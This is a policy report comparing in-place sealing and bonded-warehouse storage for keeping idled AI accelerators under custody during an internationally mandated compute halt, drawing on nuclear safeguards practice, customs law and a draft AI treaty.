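# Custody of switched-off AI accelerators: sealing them in place or removing them to bonded storage

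## Why switched-off AI chips would need a custodian

Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. Companies that train large AI models run tens of thousands of them in data centers. Some researchers and public figures want governments to be able to halt most of this computing temporarily if AI development becomes too dangerous. Custody starts once the machines are off, when someone has to make sure that the chips stay idle and that nobody takes them away.

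Switched-off chips could stay in their racks under seals and cameras, with occasional visits from inspectors, or trucks could take them to a guarded depot that works like a customs warehouse. Neither kind of custody regime exists for AI chips, so most of the evidence on how they would perform comes from nuclear safeguards, customs practice and earlier cases of impounded equipment, which are only partly similar to chip custody.

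If governments ordered a halt and the operators obeyed, only the operators' willingness to comply would keep the accelerators off on the first day. Switching an accelerator off does not damage it. The electricity supply and cooling plant would still be connected, and the staff who shut the racks down would know how to restart them.

### What there is to guard

A custodian would find a data center's AI chips installed in racks. A rack is a cabinet of computing equipment, and in current designs it works as a single machine. NVIDIA lists its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which has 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors, as in full production. The *DGX GB200 User Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes an earlier 72-accelerator rack, with compute trays that hold the accelerators, switch trays that link them, power shelves, and leak detection for the cooling liquid. A further network joins many racks into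 a cluster that can train a single model.

The figures for weight and power come from sellers and describe the GB300, the generation before Vera Rubin. iFactory's *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide* lists 18 compute trays of four accelerators each, a cabinet weight of 3,000 pounds (about 1.4 tonnes) and a draw of about 120 kilowatts. ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*, citing a brochure from the server maker Supermicro, gives 132 to 140 kilowatts. The newer rack probably draws more. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists four power shelves of 110 kilowatts each, or 440 in total, but some of that is spare capacity, as it is in the GB300, whose shelves total 264 kilowatts, about twice the rack's typical draw. At the same ratio, a Vera Rubin rack would draw about 220 kilowatts, but this is only a guess based on the size of its power supply.

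The price of a whole rack is harder to pin down, but the price of the H100, an older Nvidia accelerator, allows a crude estimate. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each. At that price, 72 would cost about $2.25 million. A rack of newer chips, with its switches and cooling, should cost more.

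To illustrate the scale, this section uses an imagined data center, called the example site, with 100,000 accelerators in 1,389 racks of 72. The figures below use the GB300's weight and power and the H100's price.

| | One rack | Example site |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 100,000 |
| Compute trays | 18 | about 25,000 |
| Weight | 1.4 tonnes | about 1,900 tonnes |
| Power draw | 120–140 kW | about 165–195 MW |
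| Accelerators at the H100's 2025 price | $2.25 million | about $3.1 billion |

If somebody switched the example site back on, it could pass 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and 10²⁵ in a little over a day. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues forbids training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. By 2025, only about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵, according to the *Summary* of the agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organization where Scher and colleagues work. The times for the example site are based on their calculation that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Policy proposals add up different chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. The estimate here counts each accelerator as one H100-equivalent, which understates the site's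 capacity, and assumes that the work divides evenly among them.

Because of those hours, an inspector's visit every few months is not enough for custody. The warning time, which is the interval between the detection of a breach and when the chips are computing again, is what matters. If the inspectorate (the body that checks the chips) learns of a restart two days late, a large training run may already be over.

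### How deep a halt, and for how long

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain network, had argued for speeding up defensive technologies. Critics from the AI safety community replied that superintelligence might be about six years away, too soon for that to be enough. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, answered that his first choice of regulation was legal liability for harm. If he became convinced that something more "muscular" was necessary, he would want the capability to cut the world's available computing by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical period, to give humanity time to prepare.

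Buterin proposed a capability to be held in reserve, and he thought having it would do developers little harm until it was used. He limited it to industrial hardware so that consumer laptops would not need kill switches. He called it a stopgap because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

A custodian can tolerate far fewer losses if 99 percent of the world's AI computing is switched off than if 90 percent is. Suppose one percent of the idled chips leak back into use. After a 90 percent cut, a tenth of the computing is still running legally, and the leak raises the total in use by about 9 percent. After a 99 percent cut, only a hundredth is still running legally, and the same leakage rate nearly doubles the total.

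Buterin returned to the theme in December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a pause in building large AI data centers. Buterin thought it more effective to prepare the ability to make the large cut than to slow down immediately, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025). On March 25, 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium bill (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) described its aim as blocking new AI infrastructure until safeguards are in place.

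A ban on construction leaves the installed accelerators running, so it does not raise the question of who guards idle ones. One American bill is too little evidence to conclude that no government has thought about custody in 2026, but it does show that a serious proposal for a "moratorium" can leave custody unaddressed.

### Why the chips cannot vouch for themselves

Guards and seals would be unnecessary if the hardware could enforce the halt. Buterin sketched a scheme in which makers would fit industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures each week. Three major international bodies would each provide one, and at least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not authorize one machine without authorizing all the others. If they stopped signing, all hardware fitted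 with the chip would stop running.

With such a lock in place, the location of a switched-off accelerator would matter much less, because a thief couldn't use it. But the scheme covers hardware that manufacturers build with the lock inside, and a halt in the near future would mostly affect accelerators without one. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a proposal for a worldwide "pause button", also rely on hardware limits and offline licensing, and they concede that the mechanisms needing hardware modification are the least ready for use. Scher and colleagues, drawing on an earlier estimate by Aarne and others, expect such mechanisms to need two to five years of development before they could withstand a capable state that cheats covertly. They think retrofitting existing chips might take only one to two years if authorities are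 already tracking them, but that is as long as Buterin's entire halt.

Buterin also mentioned the more modest measures of registering the hardware and verifying its location. Al Ramiah and colleagues add a chain of custody, a record of who has held each chip since it left the factory. Nobody can guard a stock of chips without a register of them, but an entry is reliable only as of the last time someone checked the chip.

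An accelerator might keep its own entry up to date by reporting its location through firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Scher and colleagues consider this kind of tracking, but point out that current chips lack the firmware for it, that owners could decline the update that would add it, and that the chips' security would probably not withstand an attack by a determined state. They see it as a supplement, useful mainly against individuals and smugglers.

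All of that concerns chips that are running. An accelerator without power executes no firmware and sends no signal that would show whether it is in its rack or in the back of a van. An inspectorate could treat a missing location report as a warning during ordinary operation, but not during a halt, when compliant chips send no reports either.

Remote monitoring can also miss the removal of chips. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to pick out data centers above about 10,000 H100-equivalents from their electrical substations and waste heat. That many H100s would draw 7 megawatts, at 700 watts each. Once a site has shut down, a cold roof and an idle substation are good evidence that it is not computing, but they do not show whether the racks are still inside. A restart of the whole example site would quickly be visible, but ten of its racks running in an industrial building with a 1.4-megawatt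 supply might not be.

A battery-powered tracker would keep transmitting after the accelerator is switched off, but it would report only its own position. Somebody would still have to confirm that it is attached to the right accelerator and that nobody has pried it off and put it back. Chips without a built-in lock therefore need physical custody, with people and devices that can show the chips are present and untouched.

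### The custody terms in MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty with terms of this kind. It would set up a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the development of superintelligence, with a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate inspections. Owners could still use monitored chips for permitted work, such as running existing models.

Under Article VII, if the technical body judges that it cannot rule out prohibited use, the operator must power the hardware off, and on-site inspectors or another method the body approves must continually verify that it is not operating. The number of sites this would affect depends on what AI models can do. Scher and colleagues argue that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing model is not doing dangerous research. In August 2025, they thought existing models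 were not obviously capable enough for such research to be a concern, but warned that monitoring might become impossible as capabilities grew. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the power-off clause could now apply to more sites than its drafters had in mind.

Article V governs where chips are kept, whether or not they are running. It applies to any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, whether they sit in one place or work together over a network. A 72-accelerator rack is far above that threshold, and four of its compute trays are enough to exceed it. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each country must locate these clusters, inventory them and bring them into facilities it has declared to the technical body. It must also submit a register of locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days.

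After that, a country must give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the technical body must approve the transfer. Inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body has arranged for certification of their destruction, so a country cannot account for a missing accelerator by saying it failed and was scrapped. The draft does not change who owns the chips, although governments might buy them or offer owners inducements, such as cheap electricity, to bring them in.

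Whether a cluster stays or moves depends on its size. Under Appendix D, an existing data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can become a monitored facility in place if its operator can fit it with tamper-evident devices and physical security. Otherwise, its chips must be moved. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents must move into few enough facilities for inspectors to watch continuously.

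The appendix gives no rule for clusters of between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 5,000, at most about 70 current racks, still has to be in a declared facility, because Article V covers everything above 16. But the appendix doesn't settle whether inspectors would go to the cluster or the chips would be moved to a site where inspectors are based. Scher and colleagues think sites of 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find and call the case of 1,000 unclear, so the clusters without a rule are also ones that a government might fail to find, or choose not to find.

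Under the draft's relocation rule, Scher and colleagues envision the owner of a small cluster moving it into a larger data center and continuing to use it remotely. Switched-off chips don't need remote access, and a building without heavy power or cooling would house them as well, perhaps better. Storing them in a depot therefore goes a step beyond what the draft spells out.

### The two arrangements and the people who might defeat them

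In-place sealing leaves the switched-off accelerators in their data center under seals, cameras, sensors and inspections. A seal is a uniquely marked device that shows whether anyone has opened what it closes, but does not prevent them from opening it. Bonded storage keeps goods in an approved warehouse whose operator is responsible for them under a financial guarantee and may release them only with official permission. Customs authorities use it for imports before duty is paid. Bonded storage would separate accelerators from the power, cooling and networks they need, but it would require handling delicate equipment twice.

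A custodian has to guard first against the owner, who has the most to gain from a quiet restart and can bring one about most easily. Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of an AI chip at typically only a few years, so a two-year halt could use up much of the working life of a $3 billion stock. In a sealed data center, the owner's technicians could break the seals and restore power, and the only warning time would be the time the machines take to start. If the chips were in a depot, the owner would first have to get them out, then find or refit a hall to run them in. Diversion, a term from nuclear safeguards, means removal or forbidden use of the chips by the owner or by the host government (the government of the territory where the chips are).

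Thieves would want the compute trays, each of which carries four accelerators worth about $125,000 in total, even at the old H100 price. They have no use for a 165-megawatt hall, and a 1.4-tonne cabinet is awkward to steal. Smuggled chips already have buyers. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A thief may be an outsider or someone with authorized access. Sealing the chips in place leaves them spread across all the data centers, each with its own staff, while depots gather them in fewer buildings.

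The host government is the hardest of the three to guard against, because the guards usually answer to it. It can order a data center to break its seals, take over a warehouse, or refuse inspectors entry to the country. Scher and colleagues favor concentrating chips partly because rival states can then monitor them more easily and, in a crisis, destroy them more easily. But concentration would also make the chips easier to seize for a host government that had decided to break the agreement. The draft requires a country that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, to disable its clusters or send them to a place abroad approved by the coalition's Executive Council. These terms work only if the departing government cooperates while the chips are still on its soil. The draft mentions keeping key hardware in third countries from the start as a stronger option.

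## Sealing accelerators where they stand

Nuclear inspectors already do much of what in-place sealing would require. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure a stock of material and months later need to know whether any of it has moved. Measuring everything again on every visit would be slow, and spent reactor fuel is hard to reach. The agency therefore tries to maintain what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nothing has been moved, swapped or altered since the last check.

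The IAEA monitors items through containment and surveillance. Its safeguards glossary defines containment as the structures, containers or equipment that keep anyone from reaching or moving the items undetected. Surveillance is observation by inspectors or recording instruments. A storeroom or a steel cask can serve as containment only if an inspector can later tell whether someone has opened it, which is why it needs a seal. The inspector has to examine the enclosure and the seal's wire as well as the seal, since an intact seal on a door proves little if there is a hole in the wall.

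### Seals that need a visit

The IAEA's traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a copper and brass capsule about the size of a coin. *Small device, big effect* (Wagman, 2022) describes how an inspector runs a wire around the item, joins the ends in a metal base and snaps a cap over them. On a later visit, the inspector checks the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna. Staff there compare the random scratches and solder smears inside the cap with pictures from the day of installation, according to the IAEA's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*.

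The metal seal is cheap and quick to attach, but the inspector leaves the site without knowing for certain that it is genuine. A delay in confirming this is tolerable for spent fuel, because nobody can turn the fuel into a weapon in a couple of days. If a data center were restarted, the tolerable delay would be only hours.

The replacement, which the IAEA calls the field verifiable passive seal, can be checked without a trip to Vienna. It is made of aluminum and polycarbonate and needs no tools, battery or maintenance. Inspectors take three reference photographs with a special reader when they attach a seal, then photograph it again at the next visit and compare. When it demonstrated the device, the IAEA explained that the reader also logs who attached or checked each seal, when and where, which inspectors used to track by hand. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards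 Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes the need to balance cost, security and usability in replacing a seal that had become part of the agency's culture. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that the changeover was still gradual.

Neither seal transmits anything. If someone opened a rack the day after an inspection, the inspectorate would find out at the next one.

### Seals and cameras that keep a record

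An electronic seal closes a loop of optical fiber and sends a pulse of light around it about eight times a second. If the loop opens, the seal records the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open. The model in the 2011 handbook can monitor more than 1,000 meters of fiber, and up to 32 of these seals can share one connection. Each seal's main batteries last two years, the length of the longest halt Buterin proposed. If someone breaks into the housing, the seal erases the cryptographic keys that authenticate its messages. Inspectors can query the seal remotely. The IAEA has begun replacing it with a newer model, which was in use at eight facilities in four countries by mid-2025.

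Cameras cover the space around the seals. Under the IAEA's rule, a camera should take pictures often enough to capture an item at least twice while someone is moving it, so that inspectors can see which way it went. The interval therefore depends on the fastest possible removal. A compute tray is much easier to carry off than a fuel cask, so a data hall would need more frequent pictures. One of the agency's older cameras could store 150,000 images on a card, enough for 104 days at one a minute but less than two days at one a second, the fastest rate of the system that the IAEA planned as its successor. A camera can save storage by recording only when the scene changes, which should happen rarely in an idle hall.

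The images need protection too, because the building's owner can reach the camera for months. The IAEA's cameras authenticate each image, so that an inspector can tell whether someone has altered or replaced it, and encrypt it so that outsiders cannot view it. Newer models keep the sensitive parts inside an electronically sealed core. The IAEA reported availability above 99.9 percent for its cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems over the year to June 2025. It also credited them with helping to maintain continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access.

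### Why two measures cover the same items

Where stored material is hard to reach, the IAEA often puts two devices on the same route out, such as two kinds of seal or a seal and a camera. Inspectors then don't have to remeasure the material whenever one device fails. If a seal's battery dies but the camera shows an empty corridor throughout, they still know that nothing was taken out that way. The agency has typically paired fiber-optic seals with the old metal ones for this reason, according to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*.

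The devices must be independent. If each of two devices is out of action one-thousandth of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are out together only one-millionth of the time. But if one fault can disable both, the second device adds almost nothing. The handbook therefore calls for devices that do not share a mode of failure or tampering.

In a data center, a power loss is the most obvious fault that could disable several monitoring devices at once. A halt begins by cutting power to the racks, and a careless disconnection could also cut off the cameras, the lights and the network link, so the monitoring equipment needs its own circuit and batteries. IAEA equipment ranges from a camera server that runs for about 48 hours without outside power to a portable camera that lasts up to 100 days. Cameras also need light to record anything useful, so the agency developed battery-powered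 lights as a backup.

### From a fuel store to a data hall

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes the IAEA's seals as the most significant precedent for detailed inspection of hardware. No inspectorate has yet tried sealing hardware in a data center, so the sequence below is adapted from the IAEA's method.

The best time to count accelerators is before they are switched off. A running chip can identify itself through attestation, a cryptographic exchange that shows a third party that the device is, for example, a genuine NVIDIA product. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, suggests extending such checks to whole data centers. Once the power is off, inspectors have to slide out trays and read labels, and the example site has about 25,000 trays. But attestation relies on the manufacturer's security. Cankaya,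 in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to withstand foreign governments, or even their own. An inspectorate would probably want attestation from every accelerator and a physical check of some.

If a count takes days, an owner could present the same tray twice. The IAEA uses seals and cameras to prevent double counting in its inventories, and it sometimes "freezes" material by sealing it until the agency can measure it. Inspectors could likewise seal every rack on the first day, then open, count and reseal them one at a time.

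The next step is to cut the power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) propose unplugging a data center from both its main and backup supplies, which they rate as highly feasible within a year. They recommend keeping other important computing out of AI data centers, since unplugging the building would stop that too. At an existing site that houses both, technicians would have to disconnect rack by rack. Technicians would also have to decide whether to drain the coolant. If it stays in the pipes, the leak detectors need a separate power supply.

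Sealing a rack is harder than sealing a room because cables and hoses enter it, and its neighbors may stand too close for an inspector to see its sides. Nuclear inspectors have similar trouble seeing the backs and bottoms of containers. In *Current Research on Containment Technologies for Verification Activities*, Smartt, Krementz and Kuhn describe a conductive fabric that could help. It wraps the whole object and measures its own electrical resistance. In one test, they cut through a piece about 30 centimeters square. Its resistance had risen by only 2.5 percent just before the two halves separated, then shot up when they did. The fabric was an early prototype, and temperature also shifts the readings slightly, so calibration would matter.

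A cabinet that closes completely would be simpler to seal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) already requires shielded rack enclosures for systems that process the most closely guarded AI models, because a hostile state could extract information from the systems' electromagnetic emissions. An inspectorate could also use these enclosures for custody. The shielding blocks radio signals, so a wireless seal would have to be on the outside.

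Inspectors would then attach the seals, start the cameras and power sensors, and test the link to their office before leaving. Aarne's proposal includes tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access and verifiable controls on who enters. Both would be less disruptive in an idle hall than in a working one, because few people need to enter. The IAEA finds cameras most effective in storage areas because there is similarly little activity there that an inspector could mistake for a removal.

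On each return visit, inspectors would read the seals, look over the enclosures, review the camera record, open a sample of racks to check the contents, and replace any aging seals. White, Parada and colleagues (2024) at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tested a prototype seal whose filling turns black when air gets in, described in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*. Every version that a wire could pass through also darkened on its own, enough after three or four months that an inspector might suspect tampering. The IAEA does not use the prototype, but the result is a good reason to test any new seal for the full length of a halt before relying on thousands of them.

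The IAEA does not treat a broken seal or a gap in a recording as proof that material is missing, and it ultimately settles such cases by verifying the material. Inspectors could likewise open the rack and compare its 18 trays with the register. But a recount settles less for chips than it does for plutonium. It would show whether the accelerators are present, but not whether someone had used them to train a model the previous weekend, because they would look the same afterward. Only a record made at the time can show that, so a seal needs a power meter beside it.

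### How large an enclosure to seal

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on security devices for accelerators, lists possible enclosures for a single chip, a tray, a whole rack or something larger. For a halt, the practical places to seal are the building, the hall, the rack and the rack's power connection.

The comparison below assumes that the example site is one building with 30 doors, loading docks and hatches to close. The building has ten halls, each with six openings and about 139 racks. Each rack has a front door, a rear door and four power connections, one for each power shelf in the newest design. The last column again counts each accelerator as one H100, so newer chips would be faster.

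| What the seals close | Seals needed | Accelerators in doubt if one seal fails | Time for those accelerators to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 30 | 100,000 | about 3 hours |
| Hall | 60 | about 10,000 | about 28 hours |
| Rack | 2,778 | 72 | about 5 months |
| Rack power connections | 5,556 | 72, as to use only | about 5 months |

Using two different seals at every point would double the second column.

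The last column matters as much as the third. An inspectorate that loses track of one rack has weeks to sort the matter out before those 72 accelerators could do anything the draft treaty forbids. If it loses track of the building, it has an afternoon. (An owner who opened many racks at once would shorten the time, but would also set off many alarms.)

Small enclosures produce more false alarms but leave fewer accelerators in doubt overall. If each seal has a probability *p* of failing without tampering in a year, and a site holds *N* accelerators in *m* enclosures with *k* seals each, the expected number of failures a year is *p* × *k* × *m*. Each failure puts *N*/*m* accelerators in doubt, so the expected total is *p* × *k* × *N*. The number of enclosures cancels out, so for a given site and failure rate, the total depends only on the number of seals per enclosure. If, for illustration,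 one seal in a thousand fails each year, the example site would average about three false alarms a year with sealed racks, putting a total of 200 accelerators in doubt. With a sealed building, it would average one false alarm in 33 years, but that alarm would put all 100,000 accelerators in doubt, which averages 3,000 a year.

The case for sealing racks is therefore strong, and the objection is labor. The IAEA verified about 17,000 passive seals worldwide in 2021. Checking each rack seal once a year at this site alone would take about a sixth as many checks. Money is less of an obstacle. Cankaya suggests that verification equipment should cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. One percent of the cost of the example site's accelerators is $31 million, or more than $11,000 per rack seal, although that sum would also have to cover cameras and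 meters.

Some options between sealing each rack and sealing the whole hall would save labor. One long fiber loop could run through the doors of a whole row. With 20 racks to a row, 70 seals would cover the site, and a break in one loop would put 1,440 accelerators in doubt. The IAEA also has a laser curtain that detects anyone entering a marked-off part of a store, which it describes as an efficient alternative to sealing each cask. By the end of 2024, it had installed curtains at five facilities. For stores with very many seals, Smartt's *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* describes a prototype seal that inspectors can identify from a distance. It was designed to save inspectors time and reduce their radiation exposure at fuel stores, and the time saving would carry over to racks.

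Sealing only the power connections looks like the worst option in the table. It needs the most seals, and even if they all stay intact, someone may have emptied the racks behind them. Sealing the switches upstream would take fewer seals. If each switchboard feeds 20 racks and has a main and a backup switch, 140 would be enough. These seals could not replace rack or hall seals, but they would be a sensible addition because an owner would have to break them too before restarting.

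Building seals fail at an idle data center because guards, electricians and fire-safety inspectors still go in and out. An inspector checking the seals can learn very little if people open the building every day, though building seals would suit a site that everybody had left.

### What power and heat readings reveal

One rack uses less than 0.1 percent of the electricity at a working site of this size, but after a shutdown its draw is easy to detect. If lights, cameras and fire detectors in an idle hall draw 50 kilowatts (an assumed figure), switching on one 120-kilowatt rack more than triples the reading. Even a single compute tray, at roughly 7 kilowatts, would noticeably raise a steady load. A meter on each switchboard would also show which group of racks to inspect.

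A meter that keeps a running total also records electricity use when its link to the inspectorate is down. If the link failed for a weekend, a rack that ran throughout would still add more than 5,700 kilowatt-hours to the total, which inspectors could read at their next visit. The IAEA's electronic seals likewise store events internally, whether or not anyone is monitoring them remotely.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat, so the cooling water offers a second reading by a different technique. The IAEA does this at research reactors. It measures the temperature and flow of the coolant to calculate how much power the reactor has really produced, which can reveal undeclared use. For water, the heat in kilowatts is the flow in kilograms per second, times 4.19, times the rise in temperature in degrees Celsius. A rack that gives 120 kilowatts to a flow of 2 kilograms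 per second warms the water by about 14 degrees. (In practice, some of the heat escapes into the air.)

Temperature sensors on individual racks would easily detect a rack that had been switched on, but a sensor on the shared return pipe might miss it. If the same flow runs through all 139 racks in a hall and only one is on, the water in the shared pipe warms by a tenth of a degree, which ordinary variation could hide. Switching off the pumps and treating any flow as an alarm would also catch it easily, because a liquid-cooled rack cannot run for long without coolant.

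Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) caution in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that using power meters and similar sensors to check what AI data centers are doing still poses unsolved technical problems. But they want to verify what a working cluster is computing, which is harder. During a halt, the inspectorate only has to tell whether the accelerators are on, and the sensors would reveal almost nothing about the owner's models. Two items on their list of unfinished work would still apply: finding or building suitable sensors, and designing tamper-proof enclosures for servers.

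A meter on the utility's cable does not register power from a generator behind the building, so Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to know what power generation a site has. The more serious limitation is that neither meters nor satellites can distinguish an empty rack from a full idle one. If someone carried a tray out of the hall, the meter would stay at zero, so the inspectorate has to rely on seals, cameras and counts to show that the chips are still there.

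### Entry through a sealed door

The IAEA's handbook stresses that seals offer no physical protection, and a government can remove them openly, as North Korea did at its Yongbyon nuclear site. Skilled adversaries can also defeat seals without leaving obvious signs, so White and colleagues recommend replacing individual seals regularly and retiring whole designs after a time. Cankaya does not expect a complete technical solution to this problem soon and would add continuous physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or even vetted guards.

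*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes tamper-evident enclosures as useful where inspectors can reach the accelerators and misuse does not have to be prevented immediately. A halted data center meets the first condition. It meets the second if the owner opens one rack, but not if the owner opens every rack at the example site. Sealing in place is therefore adequate against small-scale cheating. Against a full restart, it provides a prompt alarm at best, and someone outside the building has to be ready to act on it within hours.

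Seals have the advantage of not physically keeping anyone out, so firefighters can still get in. People also need to enter when pipes leak, smoke detectors go off or backup batteries need replacing, and a custody agreement that forbade entry would be dangerous and would not last. The IAEA's rules allow for such entry. If someone breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency, the agency expects notice by the fastest means available. For foreseeable work, it can agree with the government in advance that the operator may remove a seal after giving notice.

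A data center could adopt the same rules. For planned repairs, inspectors would attend or watch by camera. In an emergency, staff would go in at once, report the entry, and leave the cameras running. The IAEA already lets operators attach one type of electronic seal themselves, as long as inspectors verify it before anyone detaches it. An operator could use such a seal to reseal a hall after a fire alarm, which would limit the gap in the record to the hours of the emergency instead of the days until an inspector arrived.

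Seals on individual racks greatly reduce the work inspectors have to do after such entries. If the only seal is on the hall door, inspectors can no longer be sure of any of the 10,000 accelerators after a fire crew enters, and they may have to open all 139 racks. If each rack has its own seal, a fire crew can cross the hall without opening any, and inspectors only have to check the racks that somebody opened.

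Frequent emergencies would still be suspicious. Cankaya points out that cheating becomes more attractive if the cheater can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, and that an inspectorate that treats every fault as a violation will soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary false alarms look like, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive inquiries that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice. For a leaking rack, the inspectorate might first check the camera footage and the meter's running total, then recount the trays, and finally examine the failed part. If the hall has leaked three times in a month, it might reasonably start with the recount.

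## Holding accelerators in bonded warehouses

When an importer stores wine in a bonded warehouse, the importer still owns it and the warehouse keeper holds it, but neither may remove it until customs officials issue a permit. The same arrangement would suit switched-off accelerators. If the depot lacked high-capacity power and cooling, the keeper could not run the chips there, even by colluding with the owner.

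Existing customs law would not cover most of the chips, because it deals with imported goods on which duty is unpaid. Accelerators already working in a data center have either cleared customs or never crossed a border. A government would have to pass a new law modeled on the customs rules, with some changes.

### From entry to release

The current American rules are in *Customs Warehouses, Container Stations and Control of Merchandise Therein*, published in the eCFR, the online text of the federal regulations. Anyone who wants to run a bonded warehouse applies to the port director, the senior customs official at the nearest port. The application includes a blueprint showing the building's openings, evidence of fire insurance, and a certificate that the record-keeping system meets the rules. The director may investigate the applicant's character and finances and take employees' fingerprints.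 The building must keep intruders out unless they break in with "such violence as to make the entry easy to detect", so the walls, like a seal, help show whether someone has got in.

When goods arrive, the keeper and the carrier compare them with the paperwork and have 15 days to sign a joint report of any discrepancy. From then on, the keeper is responsible for the quantity and condition on record. The keeper must be able to trace every item to a customs entry number, know where in the building it is, and show each receipt and withdrawal. At least once a year, the keeper counts everything, after telling customs the date so that officers can attend.

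To take goods out, the owner normally applies for a withdrawal permit. The warehouse keeper remains responsible for the goods until a carrier signs for them. A keeper who releases goods without a permit owes liquidated damages, a penalty whose basis the bond sets in advance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Warehouse and Rewarehouse Entries and Withdrawals*, the owner, importer or consignee bears the expense and risk of goods while they are in the warehouse. Goods can stay for up to five years, well beyond the one or two years of Buterin's proposed halt.

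Article 242 of the EU's customs code, *Regulation (EU) No 952/2013* (2013), also makes both the holder of the warehouse authorization and the holder of the procedure (usually whoever placed the goods in the warehouse) responsible for ensuring that nobody removes the goods from customs supervision. The authorization for a public warehouse can depart from this rule. A proposed new code, the subject of the European Parliament's *Establishing the Union Customs Code and the European Union Customs Authority* (2024), would repeal the regulation. For accelerators, it would be safer to hold both parties responsible without exceptions.

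The biggest change to bonded-warehouse rules would be to the conditions for release. An importer can take most goods out of bond at any time by paying the duty. During a halt, no payment should release an accelerator, and release would require a permit from the inspectorate. Legislators would also have to exclude what American rules call class 2 warehouses, where a company stores only its own goods, because the accelerators' owner would also be their keeper. Better models are class 3, a public warehouse that stores other people's imports, and class 1, premises that the government owns or leases.

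Some bonded warehouse rules that are sensible for wine would be too loose for chips. American warehouse keepers may treat identical goods as interchangeable and record the oldest as leaving first. If two accelerators of the same model qualified as identical, someone could replace a working chip with a dead one without changing the count. A chip depot would therefore need to track every serial number.

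The threshold for reporting losses is another problem. A keeper must report any suspected theft at once, but must immediately report an unexplained shortage only if it reaches 1 percent of an entry's value or involves more than $100 in duty and taxes. If the whole example site came in as one entry, free of duty and tax, the keeper could leave an unexplained shortage of 999 accelerators, almost 14 racks, for the annual report.

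US Customs agreed to stop requiring aisles in bonded warehouses after a commenter objected that space was precious (Federal Register, 1997). Warehouse keepers now have a "reasonable time" to produce goods for inspection. If crates of accelerators stood ten deep, that could give a keeper enough time to bring back any that had been moved elsewhere.

### From government padlocks to spot checks

American officials once held keys to bonded warehouses and worked inside them. The law first required resident inspectors at distilleries in 1866, when tax evasion was rampant, according to *Alcohol and Tobacco Excise Taxes* (1977), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office.

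Resident officials could also be bribed. Bourbon Veach (2019), a whiskey-history site, describes the Whiskey Ring, in which corrupt gaugers, the officials who measured spirits, under-reported how much whiskey went into bond. They and the distillers shared the profits with the Republican Party. Treasury agents raided several distilleries in 1875, and prosecutors won 110 convictions. Bourbon Veach's *The Whiskey Ring* (2020) explains that bonded warehouses then had to have two padlocks, with the distiller holding one key and the gauger the other, and that distillers had to run their pipes in the open. Two padlocks stop either keyholder from acting alone but don't stop them from colluding, as they had in the Ring, so visible pipes were probably the better safeguard against a repeat.

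Over the next century, the government handed more of the work to warehouse keepers. A 1957 circular on the website of TTB, the federal alcohol tax bureau, describes moving duties from government officers to warehouse keepers to reduce delays and make supervision cheaper. By 1977, GAO thought resident inspectors were no longer necessary. After monitoring inspections at 13 facilities, it concluded that fewer people could protect the revenue better. The inspectors were checking production records but not financial ones, so they could miss signs that a company was paying too little tax.

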